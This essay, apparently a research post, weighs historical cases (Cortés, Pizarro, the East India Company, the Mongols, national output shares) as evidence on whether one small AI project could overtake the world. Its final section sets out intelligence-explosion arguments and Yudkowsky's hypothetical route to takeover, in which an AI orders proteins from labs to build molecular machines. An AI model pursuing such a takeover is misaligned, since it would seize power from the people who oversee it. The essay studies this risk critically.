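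Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro's men ambushed his attendants and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through him for months and then had him killed. Inca factions then helped the Spanish take the capital, Cuzco, in 1533. The Spanish did not defeat the last Inca resistance until 1572.

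In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand men, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. He took Goa in India in 1510 and Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, in 1511. His attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513 is too generous.

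The Aztec Empire had about 10,000 times as many people as Cortés had men. Kokotajlo infers that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and strategy can sometimes overcome enormous odds, and that a small AI might therefore be able to take over the world without godlike powers. He doubts that technology alone was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had practice, while no Aztec or Inca ruler had dealt with such visitors before. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations.

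Kokotajlo offers Japan as a contrast. When an American squadron arrived in 1853 to force the country to open its ports, the West had a large lead in technology. But Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government, and its leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence and modernized. This fits his explanation, though the test is weak because the Americans had come for trade rather than conquest.

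Whether the Spanish advantage in technology was moderate is also debatable, since Aztec and Inca soldiers had no steel, horses or guns. The historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish conquests mostly to epidemic disease, divisions among native peoples, and metal weapons, as he and Michel Oudijk explain in a chapter of *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007). In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, and that they came close to being wiped out several times. The Spaniards were clearly not invincible, but they may still have had a large advantage in most fights.

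### Native allies

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the familiar story that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Cortés had 2,000 native soldiers with him before the war against the Aztecs began. Tlaxcala, a city-state that the Aztecs had never conquered, then added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

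Oudijk and Restall estimate that some 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 native allies took part in the siege of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo gives figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies. The numbers are uncertain partly because the sources often count captains, each of whom led either 200 or 400 men. Native towns that later asked the Spanish king for rewards also had a reason to exaggerate. On either estimate, Spaniards made up at most about 2% of the besieging army.

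Kokotajlo mentions Cortés's allies, so he does not repeat the myth that the Spaniards won alone. But the odds of 10,000 to one compare Cortés's men with everyone in the empire, including many who ended up fighting on his side. By Kokotajlo's own numbers, the two armies at the siege may have been about the same size. The larger coalition's victory is not very surprising, but it is more surprising that the Spaniards, who made up 2% of it, ended up ruling the rest.

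Part of the reason is that the allies misjudged what they were joining. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed conquered cities and let them run their own affairs. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans therefore expected a different outcome from helping the Spanish. Tlaxcala did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century, but as a subject of Spain.

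Family rivalries helped Cortés too. Tetzcoco was a founding member of the alliance that ruled the Aztec Empire. When the Spanish approached in 1520, Tetzcoco's ruler fled to Tenochtitlan, while several of his brothers and half brothers joined Cortés, who put one of them on the throne. Amber Brian, Bradley Benton and Pablo García Loaeza tell this story in their introduction to *The Native Conquistador* (2015), a translation of a history by Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of one of the brothers. They doubt that so few Europeans could have subdued central Mexico if its peoples had stayed united.

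Spain's size also mattered. The conquistadors campaigned with almost no support from home, but they could claim to represent a powerful king, and more Spaniards kept arriving. Brian, Benton and García Loaeza describe the conquests as a relay, in which each new colony became the base for the next expedition. The Spanish settled Cuba in 1511 and sailed from there to Mexico in 1519. Cortés's 500 men were a small part of a state that had been expanding for decades, so they were less like a small newcomer than they first appear.

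Cortés captured the capital, Tenochtitlan, two years after landing. But gaining control of the core areas of Mexico and Peru took decades, according to ICT's report on Restall's book.

### The dispute over disease

Commenters on Kokotajlo's post mainly objected that disease, rather than Spanish skill or weapons, destroyed the American empires. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. An earlier epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. Over the following century, Old World diseases may have killed 90% or more of the native population. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 1800s, and critics pointed out that people there already had immunity to these diseases.

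Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. He also argued that losing 90% of the population would not have evened the odds, because an empire of five million reduced to 500,000 would still have outnumbered Cortés's men by a thousand to one. The actual losses during the conquest were probably closer to half, since later epidemics did much of the damage. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and it arrived after he had captured the emperor and won over Tlaxcala. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans in the 1300s, and Kokotajlo predicted that historians would find few cases where it let small groups of outsiders take over large regions.

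His critics answered that a society that loses most of its people also loses officers, officials and farmers, and the survivors may stop obeying orders. Its strength can therefore fall much further than its numbers. If an army of 100,000 loses 90% of its men and the remaining 10,000 split into a hundred bands that don't cooperate, an invader can fight a hundred men at a time instead of all 10,000 together.

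That is a sound objection to Kokotajlo's arithmetic, but the Aztecs and Incas do not seem to have collapsed in this way, because both could still organize. The Aztecs chose a new emperor after smallpox killed the previous one, and Tenochtitlan held out against the siege for more than two months. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, besieged Cuzco and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

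Disease may have had more effect on who ruled afterward. Most Spaniards had already had smallpox, so their leaders survived while those of their allies died. Smallpox killed Maxixcatzin, a ruler of Tlaxcala and a close ally of Cortés. According to the conquistador Bernal Díaz, Cortés confirmed Maxixcatzin's young son as heir. Repeated epidemics then made it harder for the allies to resist when Spain broke its promises. Kokotajlo himself suggested that disease might have helped the Spanish betray their allies and dominate the region.

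He once limited his conclusion to "times of chaos and disruption", but dropped this condition after reading three long histories. He should probably have kept it. Disease may not have been necessary, but both conquests depended on bitter divisions that existed before the Spanish arrived.

Albuquerque is also a weaker example than he seems because, as critics noted, he took ports and not civilizations. Malacca was a state, but it was a single coastal city within reach of ships' guns. For *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of large states on historical maps. He put all Portuguese territory in 1580, including Portugal, at very roughly 0.6 million square kilometers, much of it trading posts on the coasts of Brazil, Africa and India. The Mughal Empire in India held about three times as much land that year, and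 the Portuguese did not threaten it. Albuquerque showed that a small force can seize the key points of a trade network without help from disease, but not that it can rule a large population.

### The East India Company

The East India Company came to rule a large population without any advantage from disease, since Europeans in India died in great numbers. English merchants founded the company in 1600. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. The empire was then near its greatest extent, which Taagepera puts at 4 million square kilometers in 1690. By 1770 the empire had lost nearly all of its territory to regional rulers, who fought one another.

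The company's rise began in Bengal, one of the richest of these regions. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the ruler's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle and took the throne afterward. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces, where tens of millions of people lived.

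Indian taxes then paid for Indian soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early 1800s the company had an army of about 200,000. It defeated Mysore in 1799, the Maratha states in 1818 and the Sikh kingdom of Punjab in 1849. After a century and a half of trade, the company went from ruling a few trading posts to dominating most of India in about 60 years. The British government gradually took control of the company from the 1770s and replaced it as India's ruler in 1858, after a large rebellion.

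The East India Company defeated a divided Mughal Empire after losing to it when it was united. The empire's division does not fully explain the company's later success, because European infantry and artillery had also improved. But the company would have been very unlikely to win at Plassey without Mir Jafar's help.

### The Mongols

Temüjin spent about twenty years defeating and absorbing rival tribes on the Mongolian steppe, and in 1206 they recognized him as Genghis Khan. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million, while China, then divided among several states, had about a hundred times as many people. Nearly every Mongol man could ride and shoot, so a small population could field a large army. Genghis Khan organized the army into units of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and mixed the tribes so that soldiers would be loyal to him rather than to their chiefs.

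The Mongols also used the people they conquered. They added defeated horsemen to their army, hired Chinese and Muslim engineers to besiege walled cities, and kept local officials to collect taxes. They often spared cities that surrendered and massacred the inhabitants of cities that resisted, which persuaded others to give up without a fight.

According to Taagepera, Mongol territory grew from 4 million square kilometers in 1206 to 13.5 million when Genghis Khan died in 1227. It more than doubled in the seven years after 1215, as the Mongols overran Central Asia. They did not finish conquering southern China until 1279. By 1309 their empire covered 24 million square kilometers, or 18% of the world's land outside Antarctica. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)*, write that no other land empire has been as large. By 1310 it had broken up, and the largest part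 covered 11 million square kilometers.

Even the Mongols' rise was slow by the standard of market shares. Between 1206 and 1227, the log-odds of their share of the world's land rose by about 0.06 a year, compared with 0.08 for margarine's share of the combined market for butter and margarine. But land area is a crude measure of power, because it counts a square kilometer of desert the same as one of farmland.

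### How long empires usually take to grow

To compare empires, Taagepera defined the rise time as the number of years a state takes to grow from 20% to 80% of its greatest stable area. The table gives his figure for Russia. The other figures are estimates interpolated from his measurements.

| Empire | Largest share of the world's land | Rise time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Inca | 1.5% | 20 |
| Mongol | 18% | 40 |
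| Aztec | 0.2% | 50 |
| Islamic Caliphate | 8% | 65 |
| Ottoman | 4% | 80 |
| British | 27% | 105 |
| Russian | 17% | 235 |

The typical rise time for a large state was probably about 50 years. Large states spent a median of 130 years at more than half of their greatest size, and Taagepera and Nemčok later found, in *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, that this period was typically about 2.5 times the rise time. Including smaller states reduces the median period to 100 years and the implied rise time to 40. States that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer.

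These figures are rough. Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* compares Taagepera's areas with those of other researchers and finds that most differ by around 50%, and a few by much more. The list also leaves out states that tried to expand and failed.

*Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires* suggests that empires stop growing at about 14 days' travel from the capital, presumably because a ruler cannot control people who are too far away. Modern communications have removed that limit. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) models 14 empires, assuming that their growth slows exponentially, much as a company's advantage might shrink by a constant proportion each year. Its sample includes Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, which conquered most of Europe within years and lost it just as quickly to alliances of their enemies.

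The largest empire by land area, the British Empire, held 27% of the world's land around 1920. By population, the territory of present-day China had the largest share, about 37% of the world's people in 1800, but China had already been large for two thousand years. The Aztec Empire, which Cortés overthrew in two years, had only about 1% of the world's people. Taagepera notes that states have become fewer and larger over 5,000 years and that the trend would lead to a single state around the year 4000, though he regards such extrapolations as highly speculative.

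### The expeditions that failed

Lists of famous conquests leave out the forces that lost. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed offhand that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Expeditions could also fail in other ways.

Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men, and the Maya killed around half of them. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes how Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's former lieutenant, led 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans toward the Inca city of Quito. He found that Pizarro's men had already taken the region, and traded most of his troops for gold. Cortés lost many soldiers on a nearly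 two-year march to Honduras, and returned to find that others had taken over the government of Mexico.

If two out of about a dozen expeditions conquered an empire, the success rate was one in six. Kokotajlo would count by empire instead. He would say that small forces that attacked an empire succeeded every time, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the only large ones in the Americas and both fell. But two successes out of two are consistent with a true rate as low as about 22%, and the cases are not independent, because Pizarro had learned from Cortés. Counting by empire also hides repeated attempts, since Pizarro succeeded on his third expedition.

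The rate was probably lower elsewhere. Europeans attacked states in Africa and Asia for centuries before they could conquer most of them. The East India Company, for example, failed in 1690.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It did not use this lead to take over the world, and the lead did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading the western half of Berlin in June 1948. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

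Historians usually explain this partly by the small number of bombs. The United States had about nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe. The United States had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, which left it without an army large enough to occupy the Soviet Union.

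American leaders also did not want such a war. Voters had just demanded that the troops come home, and most officials thought that an unprovoked attack would be wrong. A few prominent people disagreed, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed such control in 1946 without the threat, and the Soviet Union refused.

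Finally, the Americans expected their nuclear lead to last longer than it did. In July 1949 US intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists tested one the next month, closely copying the American design that spies had passed to them. The lead had lasted four years, somewhat longer than most executives in the Yale survey expected a lead from a major industrial innovation to last.

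The United States never tried to conquer the world while it had a monopoly on atomic bombs, so that period can't show whether an attempt would have succeeded. It does show that a large technical lead may be of little use without the means to occupy territory, because the bombs could destroy Soviet factories and ministries but could not force the people inside to work for the United States.

### What a conqueror can take over

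How long an empire took to grow is a poor guide to how fast an outsider can take it over. The Inca state grew from about 50,000 square kilometers in 1438 to 2 million in 1527, according to Taagepera. Pizarro captured its ruler on the day they met and its capital a year later. An empire's growth time mostly reflects how long it took to join many separate peoples into one state, and an outsider may find that work already done.

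A conqueror can also turn opponents into troops. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and people tend to side with whoever they expect others to obey. If every victory doubled the size of an army, a force of 500 would grow to more than 250,000 after nine victories. By contrast, a company that wins a customer gains revenue, but the customer does not help it defeat its rivals. Conquest can stop abruptly, however, because a force that loses one major battle may lose its allies or be wiped out.

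Finally, a conqueror can take over an existing chain of command and use it. Moctezuma went on governing as a hostage for about seven months, and ordinary Aztecs kept supplying the Spanish with food and gold. After the conquest, the Spanish relied on native nobles and existing systems of taxes and forced labor, although few Spaniards spoke the local languages. The East India Company similarly used the Mughal tax system. The closest equivalent in business is buying a company along with its managers and staff, as Standard Oil did with its competitors, but the owners have to agree to sell.

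This kind of control lasts only as long as people keep obeying. The Aztec nobles eventually chose Moctezuma's brother as emperor, and Moctezuma's orders became worthless. Societies without a central ruler were harder to take over. The Maya of Yucatán and northern Guatemala were divided into many small states, and the Spanish did not conquer the last of them until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor or capital to capture, and kept their independence until the 1880s.

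## How nations' shares of world output have shifted

Conquest mostly moves existing wealth to a new owner, but a country can also gain on others by increasing its own production faster. The economist Angus Maddison spent decades estimating countries' output over the past two thousand years. His *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) lists the large countries' shares of world output, adjusted for differences in the cost of living, in eleven of those years.

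Output includes farming and services as well as factory goods. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated shares of manufacturing alone, in a series that ends in 1980. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduces his figures for 1750 to 1900. The table gives each country's share near the start of its modern rise and its highest share since then in the data.

| Country | Share of world output | Share of world manufacturing |
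|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9% in 1700, 9.0% in 1870 | 1.9% in 1750, 22.9% in 1880 |
| United States | 1.8% in 1820, 27.3% in 1950 | 0.8% in 1800, about 45% in 1953 |
| Japan | 3.0% in 1950, 7.8% in 1973 | about 3% in 1953, 9% in 1980 |
| China | 4.6% in 1973, 12.3% in 2001 | about 5% in 1980, roughly 30% now |

China's rise began with market reforms in 1978 and continued after 2001. The figure for its current share of manufacturing is based on modern statistics at market prices, so it is not strictly comparable with Bairoch's figures.

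No country produced half of the world's output in any of Maddison's eleven years. The highest share was 32.9%, reached by India in the year 1 and by China in 1820. Each had about a third of the world's people at the time, and India was a region of many states. Shares could have been higher between the selected years. Chase-Dunn, Giem and colleagues (2002), in *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System*, used Maddison's older yearly data and found an American peak of 35% in 1944. This figure is rough because they had to interpolate the world total for most years. Bursa's *How Economic Powers Have Changed in 200 Years* uses newer data and puts the wartime peak at 29.7%.

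A country can dominate a new industry and still produce a small share of the world's total output. In the 1850s British factories produced about two thirds of the output of the world's new-technology industries. But Britain's share of all manufacturing was about 20% in 1860, and its share of total output was 9% in 1870, when most of the world's people still worked on farms. The United States made 57.6% of the world's machinery in 1925. Some historians think it also made more than half of all manufactured goods in 1945, but factories in Europe and Japan were in ruins then, and the United States held that share only until they recovered.

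The older figures are weak, since for years before 1820 Maddison had direct observations for only 6 to 14 countries, according to the UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent*. Shares also depend on which prices are used, as Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* discusses. At market exchange rates, China's share rose from 1.57% in 1987 to 18.5% in 2021, then fell to 16.6% in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes' *China GDP* (2026). The United States has about 26% by this measure, according to forecasts in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. With prices adjusted for the cost of living, China has the largest share, about a fifth, and its lead over the United States is still growing.

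### People and productivity

A country's share of world output is its share of the world's population multiplied by its income per person relative to the world average. In 1820 the United States had 1.0% of the world's people, who earned 1.9 times the average. In 1950 it had 6.0%, who earned 4.5 times the average. Its population share grew about sixfold and its relative income 2.4-fold, so most of its rise came from immigration and a high birth rate on newly taken land. China's rise came entirely from income per person, which went from 21% of the world average in 1973 to 59% in 2001, while its share of the world's people fell slightly.

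It is hard for one country to produce half of the world's output. The United States now has about 4% of the world's people, so to reach half, its average income would have to be about 12 times the world average. The highest ratio that Chase-Dunn and colleagues found for any leading country was 6.1, for the United States in 1944.

These rises were also slow. The log-odds of Britain's share of world output rose by 0.007 a year between 1700 and 1870, and the log-odds of America's share rose by 0.023 a year between 1820 and 1950. The log-odds of China's share at market exchange rates rose by 0.08 a year from 1987 to 2021, about as fast as margarine displaced butter. Part of China's rise came from changes in prices and exchange rates rather than production.

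### Why a leader's share stops growing

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but some of them got out decades earlier. Samuel Slater, who had managed machinery in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 with the designs memorized and was spinning yarn in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

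Bairoch also estimated how much industry countries had per person, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* includes these figures:

| Country | 1750 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 21 | 126 |
| Belgium | 9 | 28 | 88 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| China | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 2 |

British industry kept growing after 1860, but other countries' industry grew faster, so Britain's share of world manufacturing fell after 1880. Only a few countries caught up, but they were enough to reduce Britain's share even while much of the world fell further behind. China and India had less industry per person in 1913 than in 1750. Tilly, in *Industrialization as an Historical Process*, links the spread of industry through northwestern Europe to trade and to institutions that favored markets, and its delay in eastern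 Europe to the lack of such institutions. Bénétrix, in a study of industrialization in poorer countries, finds a general tendency for less industrialized countries to catch up only between 1920 and 1990.

Trade also passed some of the gains to foreign customers, just as a company's customers get most of the value of its inventions. Competition among British mills helped cut the price of fine cotton yarn by about 80% between 1786 and 1807, and a weaver abroad who bought the yarn benefited as much per pound as a weaver in Manchester.

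Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that a country becomes a great power by adopting broadly useful technologies, such as electricity, throughout its economy. Political scientists have often credited control of a few new industries, which earn monopoly profits while rivals catch up. If Ding is right, a country can overtake the one that invented a technology by using it more widely. Its rise would take longer than one based on a few new industries, since factories and workers have to adapt first.

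### How fast growth fades

Economic forecasts often assume that a fast-growing country will keep growing fast. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested this with data on up to 142 countries since 1950. They compared each country's growth in output per person in one decade with its growth in the next. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.36, and for the last pair of decades, earlier growth explained less than 6% of the differences in later growth. A country that grows much faster than average in one decade tends to be closer to average in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A rough version of the relationship is

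growth next decade = average + 0.3 × (growth this decade − average)

If the average is 2% a year, a country that has been growing by 9% can expect about 4.1% in the next decade.

A shrinking growth gap has a large effect on a country's share of world output. Suppose a country produces 5% of world output and has a growth gap of 0.07 a year. If the gap stays constant, the country reaches half of world output in 42 years. If the gap instead shrinks to 30% of its previous size every decade, the log-odds of the country's share rise by 0.7 in the first decade, 0.21 in the second and 0.063 in the third. The total gain approaches 1.0, and the share levels off at about 12.5%.

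Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterward was 2.1% a year. The nine-year figure is uncertain, because the method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years and seven of the 28 were still under way when the data ended. Some slowdowns were severe. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly grew for the next 22 years. China had been growing by more than 6% a year since 1977, longer than any other country on record.

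If China's growth per person had continued at its 2000–2010 rate of 9.7% a year, its economy would have grown from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. With typical regression to the mean, it would reach only about $21 trillion, with growth of 5.0% a year in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. In official figures, growth per person was roughly 5.5% a year from 2013 to 2023. The International Monetary Fund expected China's total output to grow by about 4.2% in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). So far, China has grown somewhat faster than the regression forecast but far more slowly than its earlier trend.

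Fast growth lasted somewhat longer than slow growth. The coefficient was 0.44 for countries above the average and 0.07 for those below it. Pritchett and Summers say they are much surer that fast growth will slow than they are of why or when. One likely reason is that most fast-growing countries were adopting existing methods, and fewer of these remain to adopt as a country catches up. Rich countries that have to wait for new inventions grow slowly but steadily. Extrapolating from Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth of 1.9% a year around that time would have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1%.

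None of these countries had a technology that could do its own research, so the statistics are a good reason to doubt that a lead based on copying or investment will last, but a weaker reason to doubt one based on a new way of inventing things.

### Hanson's three growth modes

The largest changes in growth on record came with farming and industry. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, treats them as changes from one steady rate of growth to another, much faster one. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the simplest version, total output is a sum of terms that each double at a fixed pace:

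W(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/d₃) + …

Here a is each part's initial size and d is its doubling time. The fastest-growing part is negligible at first, then outgrows the rest. Hanson also fitted a version in which the parts depend on one another. In that version farming replaced hunting, while industry worked alongside farming, so the change to industry was smoother.

Hanson found that the doubling time of world output was about 224,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and six years for industry. The six-year figure is the pace that the fitted curve approaches, but the world economy has never sustained it, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and each increased output by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. If the pattern repeated, Hanson wrote, a new mode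 might appear within a century and double output in days.

That prediction extrapolates from two events. Even if the pattern is real, the result is sensitive to the starting doubling time. The two earlier changes sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 140. Dividing a doubling time of six years by those factors gives a new doubling time of nine to 16 days, while dividing the 19 years that output actually took to double gives four to seven weeks. Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggest a new mode.

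Economic growth may have followed a single pattern rather than separate modes. In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, David Roodman fitted one curve in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy. It closely follows the estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But the curve reaches infinite output around 2047, which is impossible, so it must fail at some point.

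Roodman then checked whether his model could have predicted each figure from earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the model's simulations each time. This suggests that the growth of the 1800s was a break with the past. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024) similarly reports that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. The evidence on farming is much weaker, because nobody measured output then. Roodman's first figure is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

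Even a correct model of world growth would not show who gains from it. If thousands of firms all doubled their output every two weeks, their shares might hardly change.

### The blacksmith, the farmer and the first humans

Hanson argues that the gains from industry spread widely. Industry required thousands of inventions in thousands of places, so no blacksmith could have invented it alone and used it to take over the world. Richard Arkwright came closer than most, because his water-powered spinning machine, patented in 1769, helped start the factory system. But a court cancelled his main patents in 1785, and when he died in 1792 he was worth about half a million pounds, well under 1% of Britain's yearly income.

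Hanson's critics say he is looking at the wrong scale. They argue that a small group took over in each major transition. In their account, a few thousand early humans in East Africa replaced all other hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Farmers from one region then replaced the hunter-gatherers, and industry later made a small part of the world rich and powerful.

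Research on human origins supports part of this claim. Fossils of early *Homo sapiens* from Morocco are about 300,000 years old, and genetic evidence points to several connected populations across Africa rather than one small group in the east. The claim fits the later migration out of Africa better. People outside Africa descend mostly from a group that left 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and probably had no more than a few thousand members of breeding age. Earlier groups had reached Greece and the Middle East but left few or no descendants. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing parts of Europe with the newcomers for several thousand years. Interbreeding left most people outside Africa with 1 to 2% Neanderthal DNA. Researchers still disagree about how much the newcomers replaced Neanderthals because of better abilities, and how much because of climate or the small number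 of Neanderthals.

Farmers largely displaced foragers, but no single group of farmers took over the world. People in the Middle East began farming more than 10,000 years ago, and others invented it independently in China, New Guinea and the Americas. Within the Middle East, genetically distinct peoples took up farming, so the idea moved between groups there. In Europe, farming families from what is now Turkey advanced at roughly a kilometer a year. Ancient DNA shows that their descendants, who reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, replaced nearly all of its earlier population.

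Such replacements need only a tiny growth advantage if it lasts. A company would hardly notice an advantage of 0.1% a year over its rivals, but the same advantage would take a population from 1% of the total to 99% in about 9,200 years.

Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows how one group can keep a long series of improvements to itself. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that a better understanding of others led to better self-understanding, then to language and politics, which rewarded still greater intelligence. This chain never started in chimpanzees. He admits that humans are a single case and that fossils do not show the order of events. He also thinks farming mattered mostly for its consequences. Trade led to debt records and then to writing, and food surpluses let some people spend their lives on one subject.

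His account weakens one part of Hanson's argument. Human intelligence also took many separate improvements, yet one line of descent got nearly all of them, because genes rarely crossed to other species. So an advance that takes thousands of steps doesn't necessarily mean many groups will share the gains. That also depends on whether the steps happen in different groups and whether each group can get the others' improvements.

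### Choosing the unit

The same Industrial Revolution looks like a modest gain or a takeover depending on whose output we add up.

| Unit | Share of world output in 1700 | Peak share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9% | 9.0% in 1870 |
| British Empire, with colonies | about 3% | almost 25% in the 1800s |
| Western Europe | 21.9% | 33.0% in 1870 and 1913 |
| Western Europe and its offshoots | 22.1% | 56.9% in 1950 |

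The offshoots are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The figure for the British Empire's peak comes from Bursa. Much of that share came from conquering India, which had a large economy long before the British arrived. Only the last group ever produced more than half of world output, and it did so by 1913. The AI researcher Tom Davidson has used Britain's smaller rise as a precedent for one country outgrowing the rest.

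Larger units end up with larger shares partly because they include the countries that copied the leader. When Germany adopted British methods, Britain's share of world output fell but Western Europe's did not. Larger units also start out larger. Western Europe and its offshoots already had over a fifth of world output in 1700, too much to count as a small newcomer, and they still took about two centuries to reach half. They also never acted as a single power, since their members fought two world wars against each other within four decades, and their combined share gave no single government control of the world.

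The most useful boundary to draw is one that innovations have trouble crossing. A mechanic could carry the design of Arkwright's spinning machine from one English town to another, or across the Atlantic, so owning the machine gave no firm a lasting lead. Moving a whole industrial economy to another country took decades, long enough for Britain to triple its share of world output. Neanderthals could copy humans' tools but not their brains. An AI project whose improvements leaked within months would be in Arkwright's position unless it grew extremely fast. If rivals could neither copy the project's methods nor use its system, it would be closer to the position of the first humans, and its advantage could keep growing for as long as that lasted.

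## Whether a small AI project could overtake the world

People who expect one AI project to overtake everyone else argue that a machine able to improve its own thinking would have an advantage that no earlier newcomer had. They base their expectation on this argument rather than on the records of companies or countries.

### The case for one project pulling ahead

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI able to do AI research should grow much faster than human economies have. A company can reinvest its profits in better tools and more staff, but its staff still think with the same kind of brain that people have had throughout recorded history. The AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking, by rewriting its software or running on more computers. No firm has been able to redesign its employees' minds, so on this view no firm is a good precedent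 for such an AI.

He uses the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942, to show how much can depend on small numbers. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without that delay the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. For a self-improving AI, the corresponding quantities are how much further improvement each improvement makes possible and how long each round takes. A round of rewriting code is quick, but one that requires building a chip factory takes years. A gain of 0.1% an hour would compound to about 6,300-fold in a year.

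The argument fails if improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that they don't. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from apelike ancestors to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees'. He reasons that if a blind process could keep making progress, an intelligent one should too. But this evidence covers only progress up to human intelligence. In many problems that computer scientists study, each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and an AI that faced mostly such problems would soon stall.

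In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either stall or explode, with very little room in between. A program that speeds up other programs, for instance, stalls because it can speed up its own code only once. AI companies have so far seen neither outcome. Their progress has been fast, but over years rather than weeks. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his explosion requires an AI that needs almost no human help, and people still do part of the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

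The AI must then turn intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it learns to predict how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines that build better ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but it did not lead to molecular factories, and it gave DeepMind far less power than the scenario suggests. The route may still be possible, since AlphaFold did not solve the much harder problem of designing a working machine out of proteins.

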